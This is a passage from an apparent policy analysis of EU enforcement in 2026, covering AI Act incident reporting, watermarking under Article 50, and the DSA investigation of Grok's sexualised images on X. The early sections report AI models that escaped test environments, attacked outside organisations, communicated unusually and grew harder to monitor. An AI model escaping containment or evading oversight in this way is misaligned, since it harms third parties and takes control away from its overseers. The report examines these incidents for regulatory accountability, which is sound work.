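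US state laws have a similar weakness. Arnold and Llerena found that three of the four categories of incident that companies must report under the rules in California, New York and Illinois require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth requires, among other things, that a model deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. They argue that companies should instead report events that would change what governments know about the risks, including unexpected failures that hurt nobody. Such a rule would probably have covered all three OpenAI incidents. To limit the extra work for companies, they suggest more relaxed deadlines for many incidents.

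A deadline does not help if the company does not notice the incident. Outside researchers discovered both the wiki takeover and the RubyGems activity, although the Code suggests watching public forums for signs of how a model is being used.

### Models that never reach the market

The main legal defence available to OpenAI is that the Act does not cover the Hugging Face breach. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu's commentary argues that the duties to evaluate models, secure them and report incidents may therefore not apply to models that their developers do not plan to release. According to The Next Web, OpenAI has said the model chiefly responsible for the breach was an internal research model of this kind.

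Lawyers quoted in October thought that the exemption put the tests outside the Office's authority, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). But people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

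Article 55 gives the Commission some support, because it requires providers to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its release and use. If testing never counted, the mention of development would have little purpose. This argument works best for a model that its provider has released or later releases, and is much weaker for one that the provider never releases. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the breach, was one of OpenAI's flagship products, so the Office could ask whether OpenAI had properly assessed what Sol might do in such a test.

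Under the lawyers' reading, if two companies suffered identical breaches during testing, only the one that later sold its model would have any duties under the Act. Companies would also have the least to report about the models that may worry regulators most. Arnold and Llerena expect internal models to be more capable than public ones and to run with fewer safeguards, especially in tests of the limits of their capabilities. The EU's legislators could close this gap by imposing some duties on companies when they train a model or use it internally. Under the present text, a fine based on an unreleased model would probably end up before the EU's Court of Justice.

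### The follow-up questions

The Office first asked OpenAI and Anthropic informally about the summer's incidents. Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. Constantin, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The German news agency dpa-AFX reported these requests on 9 October in *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The same day, Virkkunen told the Office's scientific advisers that its requests to leading developers covered, among other things, whether they run models in environments the models cannot escape.

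In November the Commission asked both companies for more detail. It wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The question about the number of incidents suggests that the reporting system had not worked as intended, since the Commission should already have known of every serious one.

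On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. According to Stanciuc, a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Nearly five months after the breach, the Commission has confirmed only the first step in the table above. That is not especially slow, since it gained its powers in August, but it gives little indication of what the later steps will achieve.

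### Who can alert the Office

The AI Office can get information without waiting for companies to report on themselves. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes separate reporting channels for the public, people connected to AI providers, and companies that build on general-purpose models.

Any person or organisation can use the Complaint Tool, even if they have no connection to the company. But according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the complaint must concern an AI system that the Office supervises directly. Someone could use it to complain about ChatGPT, for example, but a person whose photo ended up in a small nudification app would normally have to go to a national authority.

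Companies that build products on someone else's model have their own channel for reporting that the model's provider has broken Articles 53 to 55, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A firm that makes a homework helper might complain that the provider never explained the model's known weaknesses. The firm must give its name, as must users of the Complaint Tool, according to PPC Land. Some firms may hesitate to accuse a supplier they cannot easily replace.

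The Whistleblower Tool is the only one of these channels that accepts anonymous reports. The Commission launched it in November 2025 for people with a professional connection to a provider, including employees, contractors, shareholders and managers (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). It is probably the Office's best chance of hearing about an incident that a company has decided not to report.

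None of these channels fits outside researchers like those who discovered the wiki takeover. They have no professional connection to OpenAI and do not build products on its models, and the agents they found were not clearly part of a system OpenAI had put on the market. They can publish their findings or write to the Office, but the Act gives them no formal way to complain about how a provider handles its models.

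If the scientific panel sends the Office a qualified alert about a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model without first showing that the company's answers were inadequate. The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts in June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve renewable two-year terms, and no more than three may come from any one country. On 9 October, the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, the Commission reports.

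### Whether the Office can verify the answers

In November, the civil society groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain published an open letter to EU leaders, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. According to Uuk's summary, they want the EU to be able to check these declarations, including how much computing power a company has used and how its models performed in tests. They also call on the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations, fines and withdrawal orders where necessary.

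Article 92 partly addresses this criticism because it allows the Office to test a model itself, which makes claims about the model's behaviour fairly easy to check. If a company reports that its model refuses 95% of requests for help with hacking, experts with access to the model can run their own requests and compare the results.

Claims about computing power are harder to check. The Office could estimate the total from the number of parameters and training tokens, but it would normally get both numbers from the company. Testing the finished model would not reveal them. To catch a false figure, the Office would need records such as training logs or invoices for computing services, and the knowledge to spot gaps in them.

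Security, which failed in the Hugging Face case, is even harder to check. Access to a model shows how it responds to requests, but little about how well a company isolates its test environments or how quickly its staff react to an alarm. The powers that Christoph lists do not include visits to a company's premises, so when the Commission asks OpenAI how it has changed its security practices, it has to rely largely on documents, outside evaluators and the threat of a fine for misleading answers. Huxiu gives a reason for caution about a company's own account. It reports that, according to safety experts who looked into the case, OpenAI staff noticed unusual communication by its models in May and let the training continue.

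The Office also has few people for this work. Stan reported 36 staff in its evaluation unit, and McNeil (2026) put the new enforcement team at 38. A Commission official told Soares that the AI safety team had 38 of the Office's 145 people. Another 34 worked on regulation and compliance. The Office has to assess answers from more than 30 companies, some of which have far more researchers than the Office has employees.

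The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French research organisation, told Soares that the Office should meanwhile concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. This focus makes sense for the risks in Article 55, since those companies' models are the most likely to cause large-scale harm. But it would leave the Office even less time for smaller providers, whose models may be good enough for fraud or fake nudes while falling far below the threshold for systemic risk.

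## Marking and labelling AI-generated content

Article 50 of the AI Act, which sets transparency duties for AI systems, is one of the easier parts of the law to check. Anyone can make an image with ChatGPT and see whether the file shows where it came from, whereas outsiders can learn little about how OpenAI isolates its test environments.

The article requires both marks and labels. A mark is a signal that software can read, and the company that provides the AI system adds it before the user receives the file. A label is a notice that people can see or hear, and it depends on whoever publishes the content to add it. Malicious users will not label their fakes, but they may publish content without knowing that it is marked.

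### The four duties in Article 50

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain who must comply with each duty and when it does not apply.

| Paragraph | Who must act | Duty | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Providers of chatbots, voice agents and other interactive systems | Ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI | The AI is obvious; authorised use against crime |
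| 50(2) | Providers of systems that generate or alter text, images, audio or video | Mark the output and make it detectable | Standard editing; no substantial change to the input; authorised use against crime |
| 50(3) | Deployers of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Inform the people exposed to it | Permitted use against crime |
| 50(4) | Deployers who make deepfakes or publish AI text on matters of public interest | Label the content | Authorised use against crime; for text, human review with editorial responsibility |

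The chatbot duty in Article 50(1) covers only direct contact between a machine and a person. An AI agent that negotiates by email must disclose that it is artificial and whom it acts for. But if a romance fraudster asks a chatbot for affectionate messages and pastes them into a dating app, the duty does not apply, because the victim is in contact with the fraudster.

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated content and to give people a way to detect the mark, with a result that a human can read. The duty also covers real material that an AI has substantially altered, such as a photo with a replaced face, but not minor edits such as removing red-eye. The Commission excludes source code, single words and image captions from the duty, so malware written with a chatbot needs no mark.

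The Act defines a deepfake as an image, audio recording or video that AI has made or altered, that resembles something "existing", such as a person, object, place or event, and that people could mistake for genuine. The creator's intentions do not affect whether something is a deepfake. The European Commission reads "existing" broadly, to include things that could plausibly exist. A realistic video of an invented eyewitness could therefore be a deepfake, but an image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not. This reading goes well beyond the ordinary meaning of the word, and a court might not accept it.

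People must be able to notice a deepfake label without a special tool, so a deployer cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark. Works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional still need a disclosure, but it can be discreet enough not to spoil them.

The duty to label AI-generated text covers publications that inform the public about matters such as politics, health or the economy. A newspaper that publishes an AI summary of a town council's decision must label it, unless a person has reviewed the substance and someone holds editorial responsibility. The review must at least check the facts, and the publisher should make it easy to find the identity and contact details of the responsible person or organisation. A propaganda site could name an editor and claim to have checked its articles, and an authority would then need evidence of how the site works.

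The Act excludes personal use, so private individuals generally have no duty to label AI-generated content, even deepfakes they share on social media. But a fraudster who regularly profits from deepfake investment adverts is legally required to label them. Few fraudsters will comply, so the main effect of the requirement is to add a possible fine to the criminal penalties.

### Fines and the extra four months

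For large companies, the maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, notes that the lower maximum also applies to somewhat larger "small mid-caps" for marking breaches. A small app company with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks a fine of at most €60,000, which may not deter an operator who earns well from unmarked fakes.

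Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026 to every system on the market, old and new, but the AI Omnibus gave providers of existing generative systems until 2 December to add marking and detection. A company can build marking into a new image generator from the start, but for an existing one it has to change the software that produces the output, build or license a detector, and test both.

Official guidance also came late. The Commission published the final transparency code on 10 June and its guidelines on 20 July, 13 days before the duties began to apply. The extra time did not cover the other duties, so from August even older chatbots had to disclose that they were AI.

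Providers do not have to mark output generated before 2 August, so many unmarked synthetic images will remain online even if every provider complies fully from now on.

### How the marks work

Signed metadata is a record attached to a file. When an image generator finishes a picture, its software records that an AI made it and calculates a hash, a short code that changes if the picture changes. The software then signs the record and the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has altered the picture or the record.

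The leading standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. *AI Watermarking* (2026) reports that Meta and OpenAI have said they will add C2PA metadata to their AI-generated images. Metadata's main weakness is that it is separate from the picture. Some online services discard it when they process an upload, and the image then looks like one that never had any.

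A watermark is part of the content. To watermark an image, software changes many pixels by amounts too small to see, and a detector looks for the resulting pattern. Because the pattern covers the whole picture, it can survive changes that would destroy metadata. Google's SynthID adds watermarks to text, images and audio.

Text is harder to watermark because it offers fewer places to hide a signal. One common method relies on the fact that a language model often has several suitable words to choose from. At each position, a secret key divides the possible next words into a favoured half and an unfavoured half, and the model leans slightly towards the favoured ones. Readers notice nothing, but a detector with the key can count the favoured words. About half the words in an unmarked text will be favoured by chance. If a text has n words and k of them are favoured, the detector calculates:

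score = (k − n/2) ÷ (√n/2)

The score is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds the count expected by chance. Suppose a model picks favoured words 70% of the time. A 200-word text would then contain about 140 of them and score 5.7. Fewer than one in ten million unmarked texts would score that high. A 20-word message would contain about 14 and score only 1.8, which around 6% of unmarked messages would match or exceed. Watermarks are therefore of little use for detecting short scam messages.

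Editing weakens the signal too. If someone rewrites half of the 200 words, about 70 of the 100 original words left and 50 of the 100 new ones will be favoured. The score falls to 2.8, a score that about three in 1,000 unmarked texts would also reach.

Even that estimate is probably too optimistic. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, simulated a text watermark in which candidate words compete in a tournament. They found that the watermark tolerated only about half as much editing as a rule based on counting the surviving words predicted. This is probably because, in many schemes, the signal at each position depends on the preceding words, so changing one word also disturbs the signal in later words.

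Delbianco and colleagues propose that detectors give one of three answers: "watermark supported", "not supported" or "inconclusive". They would set separate limits on how often a detector wrongly finds a watermark and how often it wrongly rules one out. A teacher checking a student's essay might want a very low limit for the first error, while a platform deciding which posts to examine more closely could accept a higher one.

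Fingerprinting and logging leave the file unchanged. With fingerprinting, the provider calculates a compact description of each output and stores it in a database. Software can later check a suspicious image by calculating its description and searching for a close match. With logging, the provider keeps a record of the output itself or of its creation. Editing a file cannot erase these records, but someone has to maintain the database and let others search it. A search finds only content from providers that contribute to the database.

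None of these methods is meant to identify the user. The European Commission says that marking concerns how content was produced, not who made it, and that providers should not process information about the creator to mark content. A mark can still help an investigation if it shows which company's tool made a fake, because police can then ask that company for account records.

### What the transparency code asks for

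The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026) is voluntary, like the code for general-purpose models. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission and the member states' AI Board have approved it as a way to show compliance. Its first section covers marking by providers and its second covers labelling by deployers, who can use a set of EU icons.

According to IPTC, which develops technical standards for news organisations, the code's marking section requires signatories to combine digitally signed metadata with an imperceptible watermark, and allows them to add fingerprinting or logging. Metadata gives a precise answer that anyone can verify but is easily lost, while a watermark is more durable but gives only a statistical answer. IPTC believes that only C2PA currently meets the code's criteria for metadata, although *AI Watermarking* mentions a less prominent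 alternative called SEAL.

A watermark containing an identifier can also help recover lost metadata, because software can use the identifier to find a stored copy of the signed record. This is called a soft binding, and a fingerprint can serve the same purpose. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) provides an open benchmark of both techniques for images, audio and video, with scripts that regenerate every reported number from the recorded results. Regulators could use open tests like this to compare companies' claims.

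Signatories must also preserve existing metadata when someone uses a marked file as input, as far as technically feasible, and prohibit users from deliberately removing it. They must make detection free through a public standard or their own software or online service. At present, a fact-checker with a suspicious image has to upload it to one company's detector after another. By 2 February 2027, signatories must have a common way to direct a query to the right detector, or put a readable signpost in the content that shows which one to use.

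By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed at least one section of the code, according to the European Commission. The marking section had 103 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs. Some of the 103 sell marking tools or have no large generator, so the number overstates how many important generators the code covers. Neither xAI nor Midjourney, which both offer image generators, appeared on the list. The labelling section had 219 signatories, including Lufthansa, Getty Images and the National Bank of Romania.

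As with the code for models, a company that does not sign must show that its own methods are adequate. The Commission suggests that the company compare them with the code and explain the differences.

Even for signatories, the law leaves a gap in how authorities and outsiders can verify the marking. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) points out that Article 50 does not require a shared test of watermarks, an independent audit, or a detector outside the provider's control. If a company's detector finds no watermark in an image, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the image never had one or the detector missed it. The paper warns that marking could become a "compliance ritual". Authorities can ask for access and run their own tests, but few have experience with this technology.

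Standards could help, but they don't exist yet. *Transparency as Architecture* (2026) argued in March that providers had no clear way to comply without harmonised standards for output. The code has since given them a clear way, but IPTC thinks no current technology is effective, interoperable, robust and reliable at once. Hamon, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), at the Commission's research centre, reached a similar conclusion two years earlier using a slightly different list of properties.

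### How many generators mark their output

*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators for machine-readable marks and visible labels before the duty applied. Only 38% marked their output adequately, and fewer still had adequate deepfake labelling.

The 38% figure is a share of generators, not of images. The share of new AI images with marks could be well over 38% if the most popular tools mark their output, or much lower if most people use tools that don't. The study also predates the transparency code and the marking deadline. Rijsbosch and colleagues published their detection tools, so other researchers could repeat the audit to measure the law's effect.

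Later evidence is less precise. In June 2026, *AI Watermarking* described marking by AI companies as "limited but growing" and most common for images. *Watermarks Without Verification* reports that Google introduced a text watermark in 2024, while OpenAI built one but did not release it. In August 2026, Anthropic explained how it would mark text from Claude. Some users feared that this would make Claude's writing worse, but experts rejected this claim, according to Uuk (2026) in *The Watermarking Era*.

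A simple calculation shows why the share of marked content matters so much. Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 images, of which 100,000 are AI-made, and half of those have marks. A detector that finds 95% of marks gives this result:

- marked images it finds: 50,000 × 95% = 47,500
- marked images it misses: 50,000 − 47,500 = 2,500
- AI-made images without a mark: 50,000
- AI-made images it misses in total: 2,500 + 50,000 = 52,500

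A perfect detector would find only 2,500 more images. If the share of marked images rose from 50% to 80%, the imperfect detector would find 76,000, or 28,500 more. In this example, regulators would gain far more by getting more companies to mark their images than by demanding better detectors from companies that already mark theirs.

False alarms also matter, because genuine photos greatly outnumber AI images. If the detector wrongly finds a mark in one in 1,000 of the 900,000 genuine photos, it will flag 900 of them, which will make up about 2% of all flagged images. At one in 100, it will flag 9,000, or about 16% of the total flagged. People could then dismiss real evidence from a newspaper or a witness as fake.

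The absence of a mark also does not prove that an image is real. Leaving false alarms aside, the detector finds no mark in 952,500 images. A platform that told its users these images were authentic would be wrong about 52,500 of them. Finding no mark lowers the chance that an image is AI-made from 10% to about 5.5%.

### If only honest people label

Josh Lawson of the Aspen Institute, an American policy organisation, raised the main objection to marking when technology companies made earlier promises about election misinformation. Digiday's *Tech companies make more commitments to address AI-generated election misinformation* reports that he noted the promises did not cover people who use "a jailbroken or open source model" without C2PA metadata. Article 50 has the same gap. Open-source systems must comply, but the Commission only encourages developers of bare models to add marking, and users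 can run open-weight models without it.

Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 AI images in the example above are malicious fakes, and only one in ten of these has a mark because their creators avoid marking. The detector then finds 95 of them and misses 905. It catches 47.5% of all AI images but only 9.5% of the malicious ones, so the overall rate greatly overstates the protection against rogue actors.

The objection is stronger against labels, which depend entirely on the person publishing the content, than against marks, which mainstream tools add by default. Someone who makes a fake on impulse may use the most convenient app and never think about watermarks. Organised fraudsters have more reason to look for a tool without marking, but that takes some effort, and a few will make mistakes. The 95 fakes in the example would give a platform or the police a lead they would not otherwise have.

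Supporters of marking also argue that it helps platforms sort content. The Digital Services Act lists prominent markings on deceptive images, audio and video among the measures that the largest platforms may take to reduce risks. Machine-readable marks let platforms apply such labels automatically, and in the example almost half of the AI images could be labelled this way. But this reduces the number of images of unknown origin by less than 5%, so moderators looking for malicious fakes would save little work. The AI Act also encourages but does not require platforms to preserve marks, because a platform that only hosts other people's content is neither a provider nor a deployer.

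Marking may be more useful for content whose publishers want people to trust it. A news agency can sign its photographs with the same technology that AI companies use, so that readers can check that a picture came from the agency and has not been altered since. This works even if fraudsters ignore Article 50, because they cannot forge the agency's signature. Its value depends on how many publishers choose to sign their work and how many readers choose to check it, since the Act does not require either.

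Knowing that an image is synthetic does little to reduce some harms. A label on a sexual deepfake, for example, does not undo the humiliation of the person it depicts. The European Commission states that authorities and platforms must judge whether a labelled image is illegal exactly as they would without the label.

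## Grok on X: sexualised images from a known company

The sexualised images that spread on X around New Year 2026 appeared on the public account of Grok, a chatbot developed by xAI, which also owned X. Regulators therefore knew from the first day which company to hold responsible, without needing a watermark to trace the images. The case shows how EU law works when the responsible company is already known.

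### Eleven days of image editing

X users can address Grok in a public post, and the chatbot replies in public. In late December 2025, Elon Musk, who controls both X and the company behind Grok, announced a feature that let users edit any image on the platform with one click. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that users picked photos of women and children and asked Grok to remove the clothes, add a bikini or change the pose. The results appeared publicly on X. Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine.

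The best-known estimate of how many were sexual comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The group, which campaigns against online abuse, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. Its software classed 12,995 of them as sexualised. For images of apparent children, researchers also checked by hand that the person was clearly under 18, and they counted 101. Scaled up to all 4.6 million images, this gives:

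- sexualised images: 12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3 million
- sexualised images that appear to show children: 101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000

The sample is large enough to keep the first figure's sampling error to about 1%. The second figure is based on only 101 images, so with sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

The estimate depends more on how the group defined a sexualised image than on sampling error. The group counted photorealistic images of people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, in sexual poses or situations, or with sexual fluids. It did not examine the prompts or the original photos, so it could not tell how many images were made without the person's consent or altered a picture that was already sexual. The 3 million figure therefore includes sexualised images whether or not they were illegal.

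Other researchers used narrower definitions and got lower figures. Conger and colleagues, who counted only sexualised images of women, put the share at 41% or more, or at least 1.8 million images. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal clothing in 53% of more than 20,000 images. Even 1.8 million images is far more than specialised sites had hosted. MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual content, had 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

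X was slow to remove sexualised images of children. Of those in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample, 29% were still accessible on 15 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Some images stayed online at their direct web addresses after X had removed the posts.

### What X changed, and whom it blamed

On 8 or 9 January (reports differ), X limited Grok's image editing to paying users. Futurism pointed out that subscribers could still undress people. On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer put real people in revealing clothing for any user. It also said it would block such images elsewhere in Grok where they are illegal, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

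A week later, Conger and colleagues found that the account ignored most requests for bikini images but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual content in private.

Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June, Wired journalists found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. Guides to getting around the restrictions circulated openly. Hutchinson's *X continues to host CSAM content* (2026) reports that in September, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that Grok was still generating banned content.

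X says it has zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity, and that the users who ask for such images are responsible. TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands AI undressing deepfakes every hour* reports a spokesperson's warning that X would treat people who ask Grok for illegal material as if they had posted it. The company has acted on this to some extent. According to Techdirt's *grok*, a running collection of articles, American police have arrested several people for making CSAM with Grok, in some cases after reports from X, and xAI sued a user in July 2026.

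Pursuing users is reasonable, but it doesn't address the main complaint against X. The users had typed ordinary requests, without hacking or obscure tricks, into a feature that the company had just launched and its owner was promoting.

### The duty to assess risks before launch

The Commission opened a formal investigation under the DSA on 26 January 2026. The DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) names Articles 34 and 35 as the two central provisions. Article 34 requires such platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks.

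"Systemic risk" means something different in the DSA than in the AI Act, where it refers to harm from the most capable models. In the DSA, it means harm to society from how a service works or how people use it. This includes the spread of illegal content, but also gender-based violence and damage to people's physical or mental well-being. A platform can therefore breach the duty even if many of the images are legal.

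Platforms must repeat the assessment every year and undergo an independent audit. They must also send the Commission a report before launching a function that could critically affect their risks. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists this reporting duty among those X may have breached.

X's staff would first have considered what people might do with one-click editing of strangers' photos. They would then have tested whether Grok would refuse to undress people in pictures, judged how likely and serious the abuse would be, and added filters or postponed the launch. The Commission would have received the report before any user could try the feature.

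The AI Act was much less useful in January. The AI Office could not yet fine model providers, the transparency duties had not begun to apply, and none of the eight bans then in force mentioned sexual images. The DSA already applied to X, and the Commission had been investigating the company under it since December 2023. According to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*, the Commission extended that investigation to X's recommender systems, which choose the posts people see, including the effects of switching to one based on Grok.

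The new investigation covers more than the January scandal. An official told The Irish Times that the Commission would examine every Grok feature built into X (*European Commission opens investigation into Grok’s ‘nudification’ feature*, 2026). That description does not cover Grok's separate app and website.

### What X's risk reports left out

None of the three annual risk reports that X has published under the DSA mentions Grok, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), which previews a longer study. To determine whether X could lawfully treat Grok as a separate product, Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between the two services and concluded that Grok is either part of X or a related system, and that X should have assessed it in both cases.

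The reports also treated child protection narrowly, mostly as a matter of keeping minors off the platform or checking their age. X's clearest statement on record of how it judged the risk is in one report, which called CSAM a "highly adversarial area" but still classed its spread as a "low risk item" because X had controls in place.

The DSA lets platforms leave confidential passages out of the published reports, so the Commission may have seen more than Vergnolle did. X may also have sent it a separate report on Grok. But if the public reports are a fair guide, X is in a weak position. The Commission has already objected to assessments that at least addressed the right subject, and it would be odd to treat a platform more leniently for not assessing a product at all. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Center for Countering Digital Hate, 2026) describes two examples.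 The Commission fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million after finding that its assessment relied on general information about online shopping instead of information about its own service. It also called Meta's assessment of the risks to children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary".

### Where the proceedings stand

The Grok investigation has no known outcome more than ten months after the Commission opened it, and Vergnolle still treated it as open on 3 December 2026. That is not unusually slow for a DSA case. On the same day, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced preliminary findings about scam adverts, in proceedings that began in April 2024. Meta can now inspect the file and reply before the Commission decides on a fine, which can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. If the Grok case moved at the same speed,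 X would receive preliminary findings in the autumn of 2028.

The DSA process is too slow to stop an eleven-day surge. X introduced its main restrictions under heavy public criticism, before the investigation began. A fine could still make the next company do its assessment before launch, when the DSA would have been most useful.

Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, is helping the Commission because X has its European headquarters in Ireland, RTÉ reports. On 8 September, the regulator announced its own formal investigation of X, which concerns age checks and not Grok (*Investigation commenced into X under Online Safety Code*, 2026). Outside the EU, the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation of X over Grok in January. It can fine X up to 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over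 Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

The French case is different because it is criminal and concerns Musk personally. In March 2026, Le Monde reported that prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the deepfake controversy to raise X's value. Vergnolle cites this report in arguing that the lack of safeguards was not accidental. Intent often decides a criminal case, but a regulator can find that X failed to assess a risk without proving such a motive. It is unclear how far the French and British investigations have advanced since then.

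X's only DSA fine so far, €120 million in December 2025, was unrelated to Grok. The Commission imposed it partly because it considered the design of X's blue checkmarks deceptive and a possible source of scams. X offered corrective measures, which the Commission accepted in July 2026, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). X has half a year to carry them out, according to Novinky.cz's *Brusel přitvrzuje vůči síti X* (2026). It has also asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine.

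### Pressure from the United States

The US government has taken X's side in that lawsuit. According to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026), the Justice Department announced on 24 September 2026 that it had applied to support the company before the General Court. A Commission spokesperson answered that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws that protect its citizens. The judges will decide the case on EU law, but the Commission can now expect another fine for X to cause a dispute with the US government as well as with the company.

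People who supply evidence have also come under pressure. *Saturday Rewind* (Klasfeld, 2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio imposed sanctions on Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, and links the sanctions to the group's earlier work on hate speech on X. The main figures on Grok came from outsiders like Ahmed's group and not from X, so regulators would know less if such researchers became more cautious. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh, of the research organisation AlgorithmWatch, says X also blocked a research project on non-consensual sexual images.

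It is hard to tell whether any of this has slowed the Grok case. The preliminary findings against Meta show that the Commission still acts against large American companies. They are weaker evidence that it will act against X, because X's owner has closer ties to the White House than most and the US government is already fighting X's earlier fine.

### Who would handle a repeat

If X launched a similar feature today, the AI Office would supervise Grok under the AI Act, alongside the Commission's DSA team. The AI Omnibus gave the Office powers over Grok on X, because it is built into a very large platform, and over Grok's app and website, because they run on a model from the same corporate group. The Office could therefore investigate any part of Grok that X's January restrictions did not cover.

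The European Union has given the Office stronger powers over AI systems than over models. They allow it to enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order the company to preserve data. This would help establish facts that are hard to verify from outside. Vergnolle, for example, cites press reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. But an inspection in Dublin might reveal little if the relevant staff and records are in the United States.

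The Office can also impose daily penalties on a company that resists an inspection or ignores an order, up to 5% of its average daily turnover or income. A company with an annual turnover of €3.65 billion takes in €10 million a day, so it would risk up to €500,000 for each day of delay. Since 2 December, violating the ban on tools that make non-consensual intimate images or CSAM can also bring a fine of 7% of annual turnover, slightly more than the DSA maximum.

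The order of events could still cause problems. Investigators examining an AI system built into a platform start from the platform's DSA risk assessment, so in X's case they would have started from reports that did not mention Grok. X could also refuse to let the Office use documents from the DSA case, which the Office would then have to request again. If both investigations ended in fines, the authorities would have to take the first fine into account when setting the second.

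The Office would leave action against the people typing the requests to national authorities and the police. Some chatbots now also have DSA duties of their own. On 31 August 2026, the Commission added ChatGPT to the services that must follow the rules for the largest platforms and search engines, Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards* reports.

### More enforcement or a new ban

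Vergnolle doubts that adding legal provisions was better than vigorously enforcing the existing ones. This argument is strong for Grok on X, because the DSA was already in force, it required an assessment before launch, and the evidence was public within days. A ban would not have sped up the Commission's investigation, and the Commission now has to enforce both laws under the same American pressure.

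The new ban is also narrower than the DSA in the images it covers. It applies only to realistic images that expose intimate parts or show sexually explicit activity, and a recital excludes partial nudity that does neither. An ordinary bikini picture is therefore outside the ban, even if the woman in it never agreed to it. Many of the estimated 3 million images are probably outside it too, because the Center for Countering Digital Hate included pictures of people in swimwear and underwear in its count. The DSA allows the Commission to treat large numbers of such pictures as a risk of gender-based violence without deciding whether each one is illegal.

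The EU's legislators argued that the spread of these tools had created an "urgent need for an explicit regulatory prohibition". They had a point, except about the large platforms. The DSA requires a platform to take reasonable measures against a risk, but it does not forbid anyone to supply an image generator that undresses people on request. This gap was visible in January, when users of Grok's app and website could still make in private the images that X had just blocked in public. The gap was wider for small nudification services, which have too few users for the DSA's systemic-risk duty to apply, so stricter enforcement of that duty by the Commission would not have reached them.

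## Nudification apps: a ban on tools with hidden operators

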